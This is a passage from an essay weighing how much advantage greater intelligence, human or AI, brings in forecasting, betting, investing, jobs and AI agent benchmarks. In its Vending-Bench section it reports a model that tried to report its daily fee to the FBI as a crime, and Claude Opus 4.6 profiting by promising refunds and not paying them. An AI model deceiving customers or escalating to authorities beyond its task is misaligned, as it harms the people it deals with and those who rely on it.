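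In chess, both players can see the whole board and there is no luck, so every mistake is reducible. The gap between champions and perfect play therefore can't show how much of a forecaster's error is reducible. This problem is more basic than the one some readers of Alexander's draft raised, that chess suits AI unusually well because programs can practise against themselves millions of times. Alexander replies, correctly, that this affects how easily AI can reach the ceiling, not how far people are below it.

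Alexander acknowledges most of these weaknesses. He says that he can't predict the limit convincingly, that the scale is distorted, and that some of his estimates relied on AI. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters. The anchors help illustrate what different ceilings would mean, but they provide little evidence for any one of them.

New results may narrow the range. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander reports that AI models were gaining about 0.9 points a month on the Metaculus scale. At that rate, the best AI forecasters would go from 30 to about 52 in two years, just above the most generous score for Samotsvety. That would be strong evidence against a ceiling at the human level. Reaching 56 would take nearly two and a half years and reaching 85 about five, so it would take longer to learn which of his anchors, if any,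 was right.

### When better methods pay

In the M-competitions, run by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, entrants predicted the next values of economic and business data. Simple methods did almost as well as the most sophisticated ones in the early contests. Goel and colleagues could also cite this in 2010 as evidence of a low ceiling, but later contests had different results.

The M4 forecasting competition in 2018 used 100,000 time series. The winner combined a traditional smoothing formula with a neural network, and its error was nearly 10% lower than that of the organisers' main benchmark, which averaged the forecasts of three simple methods. More sophisticated methods weren't always more accurate, and the entries that relied on machine learning alone did worse than the benchmark.

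The gain was larger in the M5 competition in 2020, where entrants predicted Walmart's sales. *Hierarchical Forecasting at Scale* (2023) reports that the data covered 3,049 products in 10 stores. The winner's error was about 22% lower than the best standard benchmark's, but fewer than one team in ten beat that benchmark. The most successful entries used programs that combine many small decision trees, mainly one called LightGBM.

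Before the contest, *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) predicted that methods which learn from many series at once would have a bigger advantage than in M4, because the Walmart series were related. Such a method can use the sales of one brand of crisps to estimate how a price cut or a public holiday is likely to affect another brand. A formula fitted to each product separately can use only that product's own history, which may contain only a few price cuts.

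Even a perfect method can't predict which customers will come in on a given day. If a product sells μ units a day on average and customers buy independently, daily sales typically vary by √μ. This variation is as large as the average for a product that sells one unit a day, but only 1% of the average for a store that sells 10,000. *Scaling-aware rating of Poisson-limited demand forecasts* (2022) therefore proposes allowing for this noise when judging sales forecasts, so that a good forecast for a slow-selling product doesn't look worse than it is.

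The choice of method therefore matters more for totals than for single products. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026) compares LightGBM, a newer kind of model called a world model, and the average of the two on the last 84 days of the Walmart data. The best of the three had an error 10% lower than the worst for whole stores and larger groups, and 3% lower for individual items. The newer model did worse than LightGBM on the 28 days that decided the original contest, with an error of 0.643 compared with 0.551.

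The leaders finished close together in a second M5 contest, on estimating the uncertainty of sales, but this doesn't show that they had reached a limit. *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021) reports that the winner scored 0.154 and the sixth of 909 teams scored 0.162 (lower is better). Even the sixth-placed method beat all the standard benchmarks at every level, from single products to total sales. Top human forecasters may likewise have similar scores because they use similar methods, rather than because they are all near the ceiling.

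World events are harder to learn from than Walmart's sales, because a typical coup or election has only a few close precedents and local facts can decide the outcome. But an AI forecaster can learn from thousands of past questions on different subjects, much as the M5 methods learned from thousands of products. Nobody has shown how much learning from one political question helps with another.

Mixing Bridgewater's AI forecasts into heavily traded prediction markets improved the markets' score by 0.005, so there is some room above those markets, at least. The Forecasting Research Institute also treats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench as a human reference point that AI could exceed. The 0.005 gain is small, but it came from one simple mixture, so the total room could be larger. The third premise is therefore unproven. The best forecasters could be within a hundredth of the ceiling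 or several hundredths away from it, and we can't tell which from the sports results.

### Persuasion

AI has become better at persuasion than Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning suggests. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

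Most of the advantage seems to come from speed. The AI models replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning that speed is irrelevant in most areas. But their prediction allows people to use simple automated tools, and the debaters couldn't even paste in prepared text.

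The effects were also mostly temporary. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

Chatbots may be much less persuasive in ordinary use, when people haven't agreed to a debate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The researchers think experiments that arrange such conversations probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot can't make people sit through one.

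Neither study directly tests whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interest. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and they often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier experiment, in which AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. To test this directly, researchers would have to persuade people to do something that harms them, such as handing over their savings to a stranger. Ethics committees are unlikely to approve that, so the best evidence may eventually come from records of fraud.

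## What a small advantage in foresight is worth

Even if the best forecasters are close to the limit of possible accuracy, so that a far more intelligent one could beat them only slightly, a slight edge in prediction can sometimes be very valuable. People also often succeed without predicting much. Both points weaken the argument for modest advantages, whose last premise is that practical success depends either on prediction or on constraints that reasoning cannot remove.

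### Long plans and short tasks

In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that extra intelligence helps much more with short tasks than with long-range strategy. They count a task as short if people can judge the work on its own merits, as they can with a piece of software or the design of a bridge. Nobody can judge a plan to raise a company's value over ten years until the company has carried it out.

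Barak and Edelman reason that a sophisticated forecasting model starts with a wide lead over a simple one, but that errors grow with the horizon until even the best model does no better than a rule of thumb. Long-range strategy depends on what many people will do over many years, so elaborate plans of moves and countermoves lose most of their value. People competing with a strategic AI would also have AI tools of their own for the short tasks. They conclude that an AI engineer may well dominate a human one, but that an AI chief executive would have little, if any, advantage over a human executive with AI engineers and advisers.

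Their evidence about people comes from the tests that Swedish men took on entering the army:

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
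| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

If quick processing of information were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the mean. In fact, doctors score higher than the executives of large companies, who earn three times as much.

This is weak evidence. Medical schools select students by their grades, while voters and company boards also look for ambition, charm and contacts, so doctors would score higher than leaders even if intelligence helped both groups equally. Executives' scores also rise with the size of the company, which is hard to explain if intelligence helps little in running one. Barak and Edelman reply that companies paying such salaries would hire more intelligent executives if it helped, which assumes that boards can tell who will do the job well. But Barak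 and Edelman also say that even human executives' performance is hard to evaluate.

One of their readers objects that scientists also make long-term plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. A proof may take decades, but the mathematics doesn't change in the meantime. Strategists therefore have difficulty because of noise, not because their plans are long, and noise grows at different rates in different subjects. In Tetlock's 25-year study, for example, forecasting skill faded much faster on questions about borders than on questions about nuclear weapons.

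Barak and Edelman are probably right that a better forecaster's advantage usually shrinks as the forecast horizon grows. But they give much less support for the idea that a small advantage brings only a small reward.

### How small edges compound

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) argues that superintelligent machines might be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning, but it also gives examples of small advantages that are worth a lot. A trader who can predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than others can dominate trading. A chess player who finds a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60 to 70% of games.

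Betting shows how this works. Suppose that a bettor wins each bet with probability p at even odds and always stakes a fraction f of the money. A win multiplies the money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the average growth per bet, on a logarithmic scale, is

g = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is highest when f = 2p − 1, which is the Kelly rule for even odds. Someone who wins 52% of the time should therefore stake 4%, and

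g = 0.52 ln 1.04 + 0.48 ln 0.96 = 0.0008.

After n bets, a typical bettor has e^(ng) times the starting sum. For 1,000 bets at 52%, that is e^0.8, or about 2.2.

| Win rate | Stake | Typical multiple after 1,000 bets | Chance of ending with less than at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 1.2 | 39% |
| 52% | 4% | 2.2 | 27% |
| 54% | 8% | 25 | 11% |

Raising the win rate from 52% to 54% doubles the edge but quadruples the growth rate, because the growth rate is roughly half the square of the edge. The bettor with the larger edge can stake twice as much and also earns twice as much on each dollar staked.

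When the market price is 50%, growth per bet is about twice the bettor's lead over the market in Brier score. A bettor who correctly says 52% leads by 0.02², or 0.0004. No forecasting tournament could detect a difference that small, yet it doubles the bettor's money over 1,000 bets. The lowest of Scott Alexander's three guesses at the ceiling implied a lead of 0.02 on evenly balanced questions. With that lead, a typical bettor would have about 50 times their starting money after 100 bets.

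These results assume that the bets are independent. If ten contracts all depend on the same election, someone who puts 4% of their money on each has staked 40% on one event. Repeating this at a 52% win rate typically loses about 7% of the money each time.

Bettors must also know how large their edge is. Someone who wins 52% of the time but thinks it is 54%, and so stakes 8% of their money on each bet, typically ends up with no gain. Someone with no edge who stakes the same share typically loses 96% of their money over 1,000 bets. Calibration therefore matters as much as insight. The finance chiefs studied by Ben-David and colleagues would have staked far too much, because the ranges they gave were too narrow.

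The calculation also leaves out fees, and fees of 4% of each stake would eliminate the 52% bettor's edge. Finally, it assumes that a bettor can stake any amount at the same price, which no real market allows.

Most decisions outside betting don't compound in this way, and a better forecast is worth nothing unless it changes what someone does. Suppose gritting a road costs a council £2,000 and an ungritted icy road causes £10,000 of damage. The council should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 20%. A forecaster who correctly raises the chance from 60% to 70% saves no money, because the council would have gritted anyway. Raising the chance from 15% to 25% saves £500 on average (0.25 × £10,000 − £2,000). The forecaster at Telling the Future suspects that the real challenge may now be working out how to use accurate forecasts rather than producing them.

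### Thirty-five dollars on Kalshi

Software developer Theo Summer used AI tools to bet on Kalshi, an American prediction market, and later co-founded the forecasting company Preseen, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Summer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, which Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* calls the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

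That is a 55,000-fold gain, or a doubling about every two weeks. A bettor who won 54% of the time at even odds would need about 3,400 independent bets to match it, or 16 a day. A person could hardly research that many questions, but Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from betting very often with a modest edge.

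Alexander asked whether the developer could do the same in another seven months, and the answer was no. The AI had already made the easy profits, and other people with similar systems had begun to compete for what was left. A bettor can also put only a few thousand dollars into a typical mispriced market before the price corrects.

This limit soon ends exponential growth. Suppose a bettor with a 54% win rate can stake at most $5,000 at a time. The limit has no effect until 8% of the bettor's money exceeds $5,000, which happens at $62,500, after about 2,300 bets. From then on, each bet earns $400 on average, however rich the bettor is. The bettor needs another 4,700 bets to reach $1.94 million, and would need about 270 million more for a second 55,000-fold gain.

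Summer's result also got attention because it was extreme, and anyone who tried something similar and lost $35 did not make the news. The company FutureSearch, whose AI finished fifth in the Metaculus Cup, gained only 6% between June and September on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio. FutureSearch avoids markets on sport and cryptocurrencies, and markets where others may have inside information, because it doesn't expect an edge there.

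People can make similar sums on Kalshi without being unusually good forecasters across many subjects. Hindustan Times' *Kalshi trader ‘Kenobi’ makes nearly $2 million, scores $928K from Nvidia bet* (2026) reports that Edwin Dorsey, a former hedge fund worker, made nearly $2 million there in 2026. Almost half came from a single bet about Nvidia's chief executive. One large win could easily be luck or special knowledge of one company, so a trader's total winnings are poor evidence of skill unless we know how many separate bets produced them.

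### Competition and investors' IQ

The stock market is far larger than Kalshi, and people have competed there for much longer. Active funds employ professionals to choose shares, while index funds hold the shares in an index such as the S&P 500. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA U.S.* (2026) reports that 79% of active funds that invest in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 in 2025, and 67% did worse in the first half of 2026. Swedroe's *Active Management's Persistent Failure* reports that 95% of all American domestic share funds did worse than a broader index over the 20 years to 2025.

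Fees explain only part of this. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* finds that 67% of the accounts that professionals managed for large institutions trailed the S&P 500 in 2025 even before fees. Another reason is that when a few giant companies lead the market, most funds that hold less of them fall behind.

Funds that do well rarely keep doing well, either. Of the funds in the top quarter in 2021, only 0.46% stayed there every year through 2025, according to ETF Trends. By pure luck, 0.25⁴, or 0.39%, would have stayed.

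Intelligence can still help in investing, but fund managers trade mostly with other professionals, who have read the same reports and have already bought whatever looked cheap. Before costs, investors as a group can earn only what the market earns, so their average lead over the market would still be zero if they all became twice as clever. The funds' record shows that intelligence gives little advantage over equally intelligent rivals. An investor far ahead of everyone else could do much better, but only until the others caught up. In AI forecasting, catching up may not take long, since general models are only about six months behind the specialised systems, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

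Among ordinary investors, who differ much more in ability, higher intelligence goes with higher returns. *IQ, trading behavior, and performance* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2012) combined Finnish share-trading records with two decades of results from an intelligence test that nearly every Finnish man takes at the age of military service. High-IQ investors' portfolios earned 2.2 percentage points a year more than those of low-IQ investors. The gap was 4.9 points when the researchers also counted the timing of investors' moves into and out of the market.

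A gap of this size compounds. If low-IQ investors earn 5% a year, high-IQ investors who earn 2.2 percentage points more will have nearly twice as much money after 30 years, and those who earn 4.9 points more will have nearly four times as much.

Grinblatt and colleagues found that the high-IQ investors chose better shares and timed their trades better, which suggests some skill at prediction. But they also avoided mistakes that have little to do with foresight. They were less prone to the disposition effect, the habit of selling shares that have risen and keeping ones that have fallen, and they made more use of losses to reduce their tax.

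A companion study found that low-IQ investors also took more risk that they could have avoided by spreading their money over more companies' shares. CFA Institute's *IQ and Stock Market Participation* (2012) reports that the variance of returns rose by 3.5% for each step down a nine-point IQ scale. Anyone can correct that mistake by buying an index fund, which takes no foresight. People can get much of the benefit of such a product without being clever enough to invent it.

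### Steering instead of predicting

The argument from chaos assumes that people need to know what will happen before they can get what they want. A reader replying to Heninger and Johnson objects that people often don't need to, and gives the example of expert pinball players, who keep the ball under control instead of predicting its bounces. Another reader suggests asking a superintelligence for plans that don't depend on predicting anything unpredictable.

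Similarly, a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees all winter without a weather forecast, because it measures the temperature every few minutes and turns the heating on or off.

Frequent correction can keep errors small even when they grow exponentially. Suppose an object's distance from its intended path doubles every second. Without correction, an initial error of a millimetre grows to more than a metre in ten seconds. But if a controller measures the object's position to within a millimetre every second and pushes it back, the error never exceeds about two millimetres. The controller needs to predict only one second ahead, however long the journey is.

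Chaos makes a system easier to steer only for someone who knows the system well enough to choose the right push and who keeps correcting it. Some of Heninger and Johnson's readers argue more broadly that chaos makes steering easier because a tiny push can have a large effect later, but without continued correction, the same sensitivity will magnify every later disturbance too.

People can also prepare for several outcomes. A hypothetical carmaker must build a factory before it knows whether buyers will prefer petrol or electric cars. A specialised factory is worth £100 million if the company guesses right and nothing if it guesses wrong, while one that can build both is worth £80 million either way. Specialising is better only if the company's forecast is more than 80% likely to be right. If no forecaster can reach 80%, the flexible factory is better, and the company most needs an engineer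 who can design one cheaply.

Steering also weakens Barak and Edelman's argument about chief executives. An executive doesn't need a fixed ten-year plan and can change course every quarter as results come in. The strategy then becomes a long series of shorter tasks, which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at. They could fairly reply that a human executive with AI advisers can correct course just as often.

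Practical success therefore doesn't always depend on accurate long-range prediction. But this doesn't show that greater intelligence brings a large advantage. A thermostat works well with no intelligence, and a genius adjusting the heating by hand would hardly keep the room more comfortable. Intelligence is more useful for inventing the thermostat, or for noticing that a problem that seems to need a forecast can be solved without one.

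Controlling an outcome is much harder when someone is working against you. One of Heninger and Johnson's readers points out that a much less intelligent rival can cancel a clever intervention by reacting faster. For example, a guest who opens a window to cool a room will fail if the thermostat keeps turning the heating up, unless the heating is too weak or the guest finds the switch. Opponents can also choose at random to make themselves hard to predict.

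Some choices can't be reversed. A government that starts a war can't go back and try diplomacy, and it may have no way to test the decision on a small scale or keep both options open. Success then depends on a forecast, and a small edge can't compound over a series of bets. The edge can still be valuable if the stakes are high enough. If the wrong choice would cost 100,000 lives, raising the chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 52% saves 2,000 lives on average, although nobody could tell from one decision that the better forecast had helped.

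## Intelligence and results in practical work

Forecasting tournaments provide little evidence of how much intelligence helps in engineering, because an engineer may never need to predict an election. Psychologists have compared intelligence test scores with job performance for about a century, and researchers have recently begun to test AI agents on paid projects and scientific experiments.

### Test scores and job performance

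In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between intelligence and job performance at 0.51, which became the standard figure. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31.

The two estimates differ mainly in how they correct the raw correlation, which is about 0.24. These studies usually measure performance by supervisors' ratings, and supervisors often disagree about the same worker. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.24/√0.6 = 0.31. Schmidt and Hunter also corrected for range restriction, which weakens correlations among clever forecasting volunteers too. Employers who hire by test score turn away the lowest scorers, so nobody can observe how badly those people would have done the job. Raising the correlation from 0.31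 to 0.51 with the formula given earlier requires applicants' scores to vary about 1.8 times as much as those of the workers studied.

Sackett and colleagues object that most of the studies tested people who already had the job, often hired without a test. The scores of workers hired that way vary almost as much as applicants' scores. Earlier reviewers had measured how much hiring narrowed the range of scores in studies where employers hired by test score, then applied the same large correction to all the other studies. Critics rightly reply that some correction is still necessary because employers who hire by interviews or school grades select for intelligence indirectly, but indirect selection narrows the range much less. The correlation may also have fallen over time. In 2024 Sackett and other colleagues reviewed only studies from this century and found a correlation of 0.22.

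With a correlation of 0.31, if we pick two workers in the same job at random, the one with the higher test score will be the better performer about 60% of the time. With 0.51 it would be 67%. What this is worth depends on how much workers differ in output. Hunter, Schmidt and Michael Judiesch estimated in 1990 that the standard deviation of output was 19% of the average in unskilled jobs and 48% in professional and managerial ones. Multiplying by the correlation gives the extra output that goes with one more standard deviation of intelligence:

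| Type of job | Standard deviation of output | Extra output if correlation is 0.31 | Extra output if correlation is 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 19% | 6% | 10% |
| Skilled | 32% | 10% | 16% |
| Professional and managerial | 48% | 15% | 24% |

These figures use supervisors' ratings as a measure of output, which they often aren't. They also use the same correlation for every job, although Hunter found a much higher one in complex jobs (0.58 for professionals and managers) than in the simplest (0.23). Both of Hunter's correlations include the disputed correction, but the difference between them is probably real.

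Structured interviews may be a better single predictor of job performance than intelligence, according to *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?* from SIOP, the American professional society for workplace psychologists. In these interviews, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a fixed scheme.

### Differences within the top 1%

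If intelligence stopped helping above a moderate level, people in the top 1% should have about equally successful careers. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth is the best test of this. The psychologist Julian Stanley began it in 1971 by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance test meant for 17-year-olds. An ordinary school test would have been too easy to separate these children, but their SAT scores varied widely.

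David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and colleagues followed the children for decades. Within the top 1%, those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to earn a doctorate, publish scientific research or hold a patent. Of 320 children who had scored at the level of the top one in 10,000 in mathematics or verbal reasoning, 44% had a doctorate by age 38, including law and medical degrees. In a separate group of 259, the figure was 37%.

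Some of this may be due to family background and the opportunities that high scores brought, rather than to ability itself. American universities select students partly by their SAT scores, and the study helped to arrange faster courses for some of the children. Parents who enter a 12-year-old for a university test are also likely to be ambitious and well educated. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing people with the same level of degree, and those with higher early scores were still more likely to have published or patented something. Early encouragement could explain some of that difference, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it, since every child in the study had been told that their result was exceptional.

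The careers of these children are compatible with a correlation of 0.31, though they look more impressive than it would suggest. Suppose that intelligence has this correlation with performance in some field, that both follow a bell curve, and that only the best 1% of performers make an important discovery. Someone of average intelligence then has a 0.7% chance of making one. The chance is 4.6% at an IQ of 135, the bottom of the top 1%, and 11% at an IQ of 156, which about one person in 10,000 reaches. A research institute hoping for one great discovery would therefore have good reason to look for intelligence, even if an employer filling an ordinary job might hardly notice its effect.

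### Simulated towns

In the 1970s and 1980s, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied how able people handled complicated systems by putting them in charge of simulated communities. In one study, 48 participants each spent ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a small town modeled with more than 2,000 linked variables. Some made the town prosper and others ruined it, and their intelligence test scores did not predict who would do well.

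In Tanaland, an imaginary African region, participants were free to improve farming and medical care. Most achieved good results at first, but then the population outgrew the food supply or new wells used up the groundwater, and famine followed. Dörner found that good mayors of Lohhausen asked more often why things happened and tested their ideas, while bad ones assumed their first ideas were true and jumped from one problem to the next.

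One reason may be that people can keep track of only a few causes at once. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that when people imagine how a situation will develop, they usually handle about three causes and six steps. If that is the limit in Tanaland, differences between clever students would matter little, but a system with a much larger working memory might do far better.

But Dörner's result is only weak evidence that intelligence doesn't help. A study of 48 people can easily find no correlation when the true one is 0.25. A single game is also an unreliable measure of skill, because one early mistake can decide the next ten years in the game. In 1981 Wiebke Putz-Osterloh and Gerd Lüer had people run a simulated shirt factory. Intelligence predicted their success when they could see a diagram of how the factory's variables were connected, but not when they had to work out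 the connections themselves.

Stadler, Becker and colleagues, in *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and success at controlling simulated systems. Intelligence accounted for about 19% of the variation in success. The correlation was strongest in tests made up of several small systems. In a typical system, the participant has a few minutes to move some sliders, watch what changes, and then try to reach a target. Several systems give a more reliable score than a single long game. But these tests are also quite similar to intelligence tests, so a high correlation is less surprising there than it would be in Lohhausen.

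### AI advice for Kenyan businesses

An entrepreneur who isn't especially clever might still benefit from intelligence by asking an AI for advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, giving a randomly chosen group a business assistant that ran on GPT-4. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profits.

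Businesses that had been doing well before the experiment gained just over 15%, while weaker ones did about 8% worse. If the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be only about 3.5%, which is hard to distinguish from zero because small businesses' takings vary so much. Otis and colleagues found that the two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but differed in which advice they followed and how they carried it out.

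A chatbot might suggest both cutting prices and finding a cheaper supplier, and an owner with thin margins who only cuts prices could easily end up worse off. The value of good advice therefore depends on the judgement of the person who receives it. Intelligence may explain only a small part of the successful owners' results, because they probably also had more savings and experience. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model might give better advice or ask more about the business first, but the owner would still have to choose what to do.

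### Research by AI agents

AI agents can now do some work themselves instead of advising a person. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments on eight problems in AI research, such as selecting the data to train a language model on. The model decides which experiment to run and what to conclude from it. A separate AI agent writes all the code for both human and AI researchers, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

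The researchers recruited 24 human experts and took the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same results (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This comparison favors the experts, because it sets the model's typical attempt against the best of about three experts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and one by an expert cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

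Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months. None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' solutions, so both were competing at combining and adapting known methods. The experts reasoned better in at least one respect. The best of them measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any smaller improvement, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

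In a separate test, models had to predict an experiment's score from its description and the results of earlier experiments. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.61 on the researchers' scale, and the researchers estimated the irreducible error to be at least 0.21. The best models' error was about halfway between these two figures. These models can predict results rather poorly and still choose experiments more efficiently than experts, because they can run an experiment and correct a wrong guess within hours.

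AI has done worse at judging research before anyone carries it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and human researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. But nobody knows which proposals would have produced better research. The test measures agreement with the researchers, so a model with better judgement would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

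### Freelance projects and a vending machine

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it consists of 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's and count how often the AI's is at least as good.

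The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Less than eight months later, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Fable 5. That result used both a better model and better software around it. In November 2026, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 alongside *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Opus 5.5, the leader in TasteVal, scored about 21% on the index.

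That is a 16-fold rise in 13 months, but the quality of the work may have improved much less. If every pupil's mark rises from 45 to 55 and the pass mark is 50, the pass rate goes from zero to 100%. But clients pay for work that is good enough, so reaching that standard is worth a lot. The best agent still falls short of the professional on more than half of the projects.

Running a business takes longer than a freelance project, and early mistakes can do lasting damage. In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, a model gets $500 to run a simulated vending machine, which involves finding suppliers, ordering stock and setting prices. In the first version, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it finished with about $840. But the model's worst run lost money. Models sometimes misread a delivery date and never recovered, and in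 one run the model tried to report its daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

A harder version lasts a simulated year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Some of the model's profit came from promising customers refunds and not paying them. A real shop that did this would soon lose its customers. Neither version has a proper human comparison, only one person's attempt and the designers' own estimate. The results are good evidence that newer models run such a business better than older ones, but not that they run it better than a competent shopkeeper.

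### Whether quick feedback explains the pattern

The largest advantages for AI so far have come in work where it can check its results quickly, such as TasteVal. Human expertise follows a similar pattern. Sotala cites a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau of experts who perform well, including accountants, test pilots and chess masters, and experts who perform badly, including parole officers and stockbrokers. Those in the first group mostly face similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein add that feedback is useful only if there are stable patterns to learn.

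Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of feedback by hiding the scores on four of their problems. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts who set the standard also had the scores, and their efficiency might have fallen just as much without them. The test gives some reason to think that feedback helps models, but it can't show that it widens their lead over people.

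Other results fit less well. Agents improved greatly on freelance projects, even though no client comments on their drafts. Among people, intelligence matters most in complex jobs, where results often take longer to appear than on a packing line. Practice with feedback can even reduce the advantage of intelligence, as it may have done among the forecasting volunteers. Almost everybody can learn a simple task with instant feedback, so intelligence probably helps most when the task is hard and the feedback is clear.

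Kenyan shopkeepers get feedback every evening when they count the takings, but that feedback is noisy. Suppose a shop's weekly sales typically vary by 20% around their average and a new pricing policy raises the average by 5%. To detect the change with reasonable confidence, the owner would have to compare about 128 weeks under the old policy with 128 under the new one, which would take nearly five years. By contrast, the problems in TasteVal were chosen to have little noise in their scores, and scoring usually takes under ten minutes. A more intelligent shopkeeper could find a better test, perhaps by recording what each customer buys or trying the new prices in one of two similar shops, but would still have to wait for enough customers to come in.

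## Constraints that better reasoning does not remove

Reasoning cannot remove some constraints, such as the shopkeeper's wait for customers or the need for experimental results, materials, official permission and knowledge that only other people have. According to the last premise of the argument for modest advantages, practical success depends on such constraints wherever it doesn't depend on prediction.

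### Knowledge that other people have

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of scattered knowledge in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". Much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular times and places, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. Millions of people each know a little of it, so no central planner, however clever, could collect it all in time to use it. Prices let people act on it anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less tin without having to know why.

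Hayek's argument is a good reason to doubt that one very intelligent planner could run an economy. It is a weaker objection to many intelligent assistants working where the knowledge is, such as a copy of an AI model in every shipping office. Computers also now record a lot that only a clerk would have known in 1945. But people hide some of what they know, such as the lowest price they would accept for a house, and they don't know some of their own preferences until they have to choose.

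In "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that most human ability is stored outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, and that a gifted child who grew up without them would achieve very little. He added that most people with extremely high IQs achieve nothing extraordinary, and that science advances at a roughly steady rate although the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

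Chollet is right about the isolated child, but developers train AI models on much of what people have written and connect them to people's tools. His point about high IQs is weak because extraordinary achievements are rare at every level of intelligence, and among children in the top 1%, the higher scorers still went on to achieve more.

The falling return from each additional scientist is harder to dismiss, though it has more than one possible cause. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* quotes a 2024 study by Ekerdt and Wu, which found that average researcher ability fell by between 37% and 53% as the research sector expanded and took in less able people. If that is correct, each additional researcher contributed less partly because ability matters a great deal in science.

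### Thinkism and the bottleneck formula

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, coined the word "thinkism" for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. On his blog, The Technium, he wrote that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading the scientific literature and thinking about it, or produce working fusion in a day by thinking about past nuclear experiments. Kelly (2017) later listed five assumptions that he said had no evidence behind them, including the belief that superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

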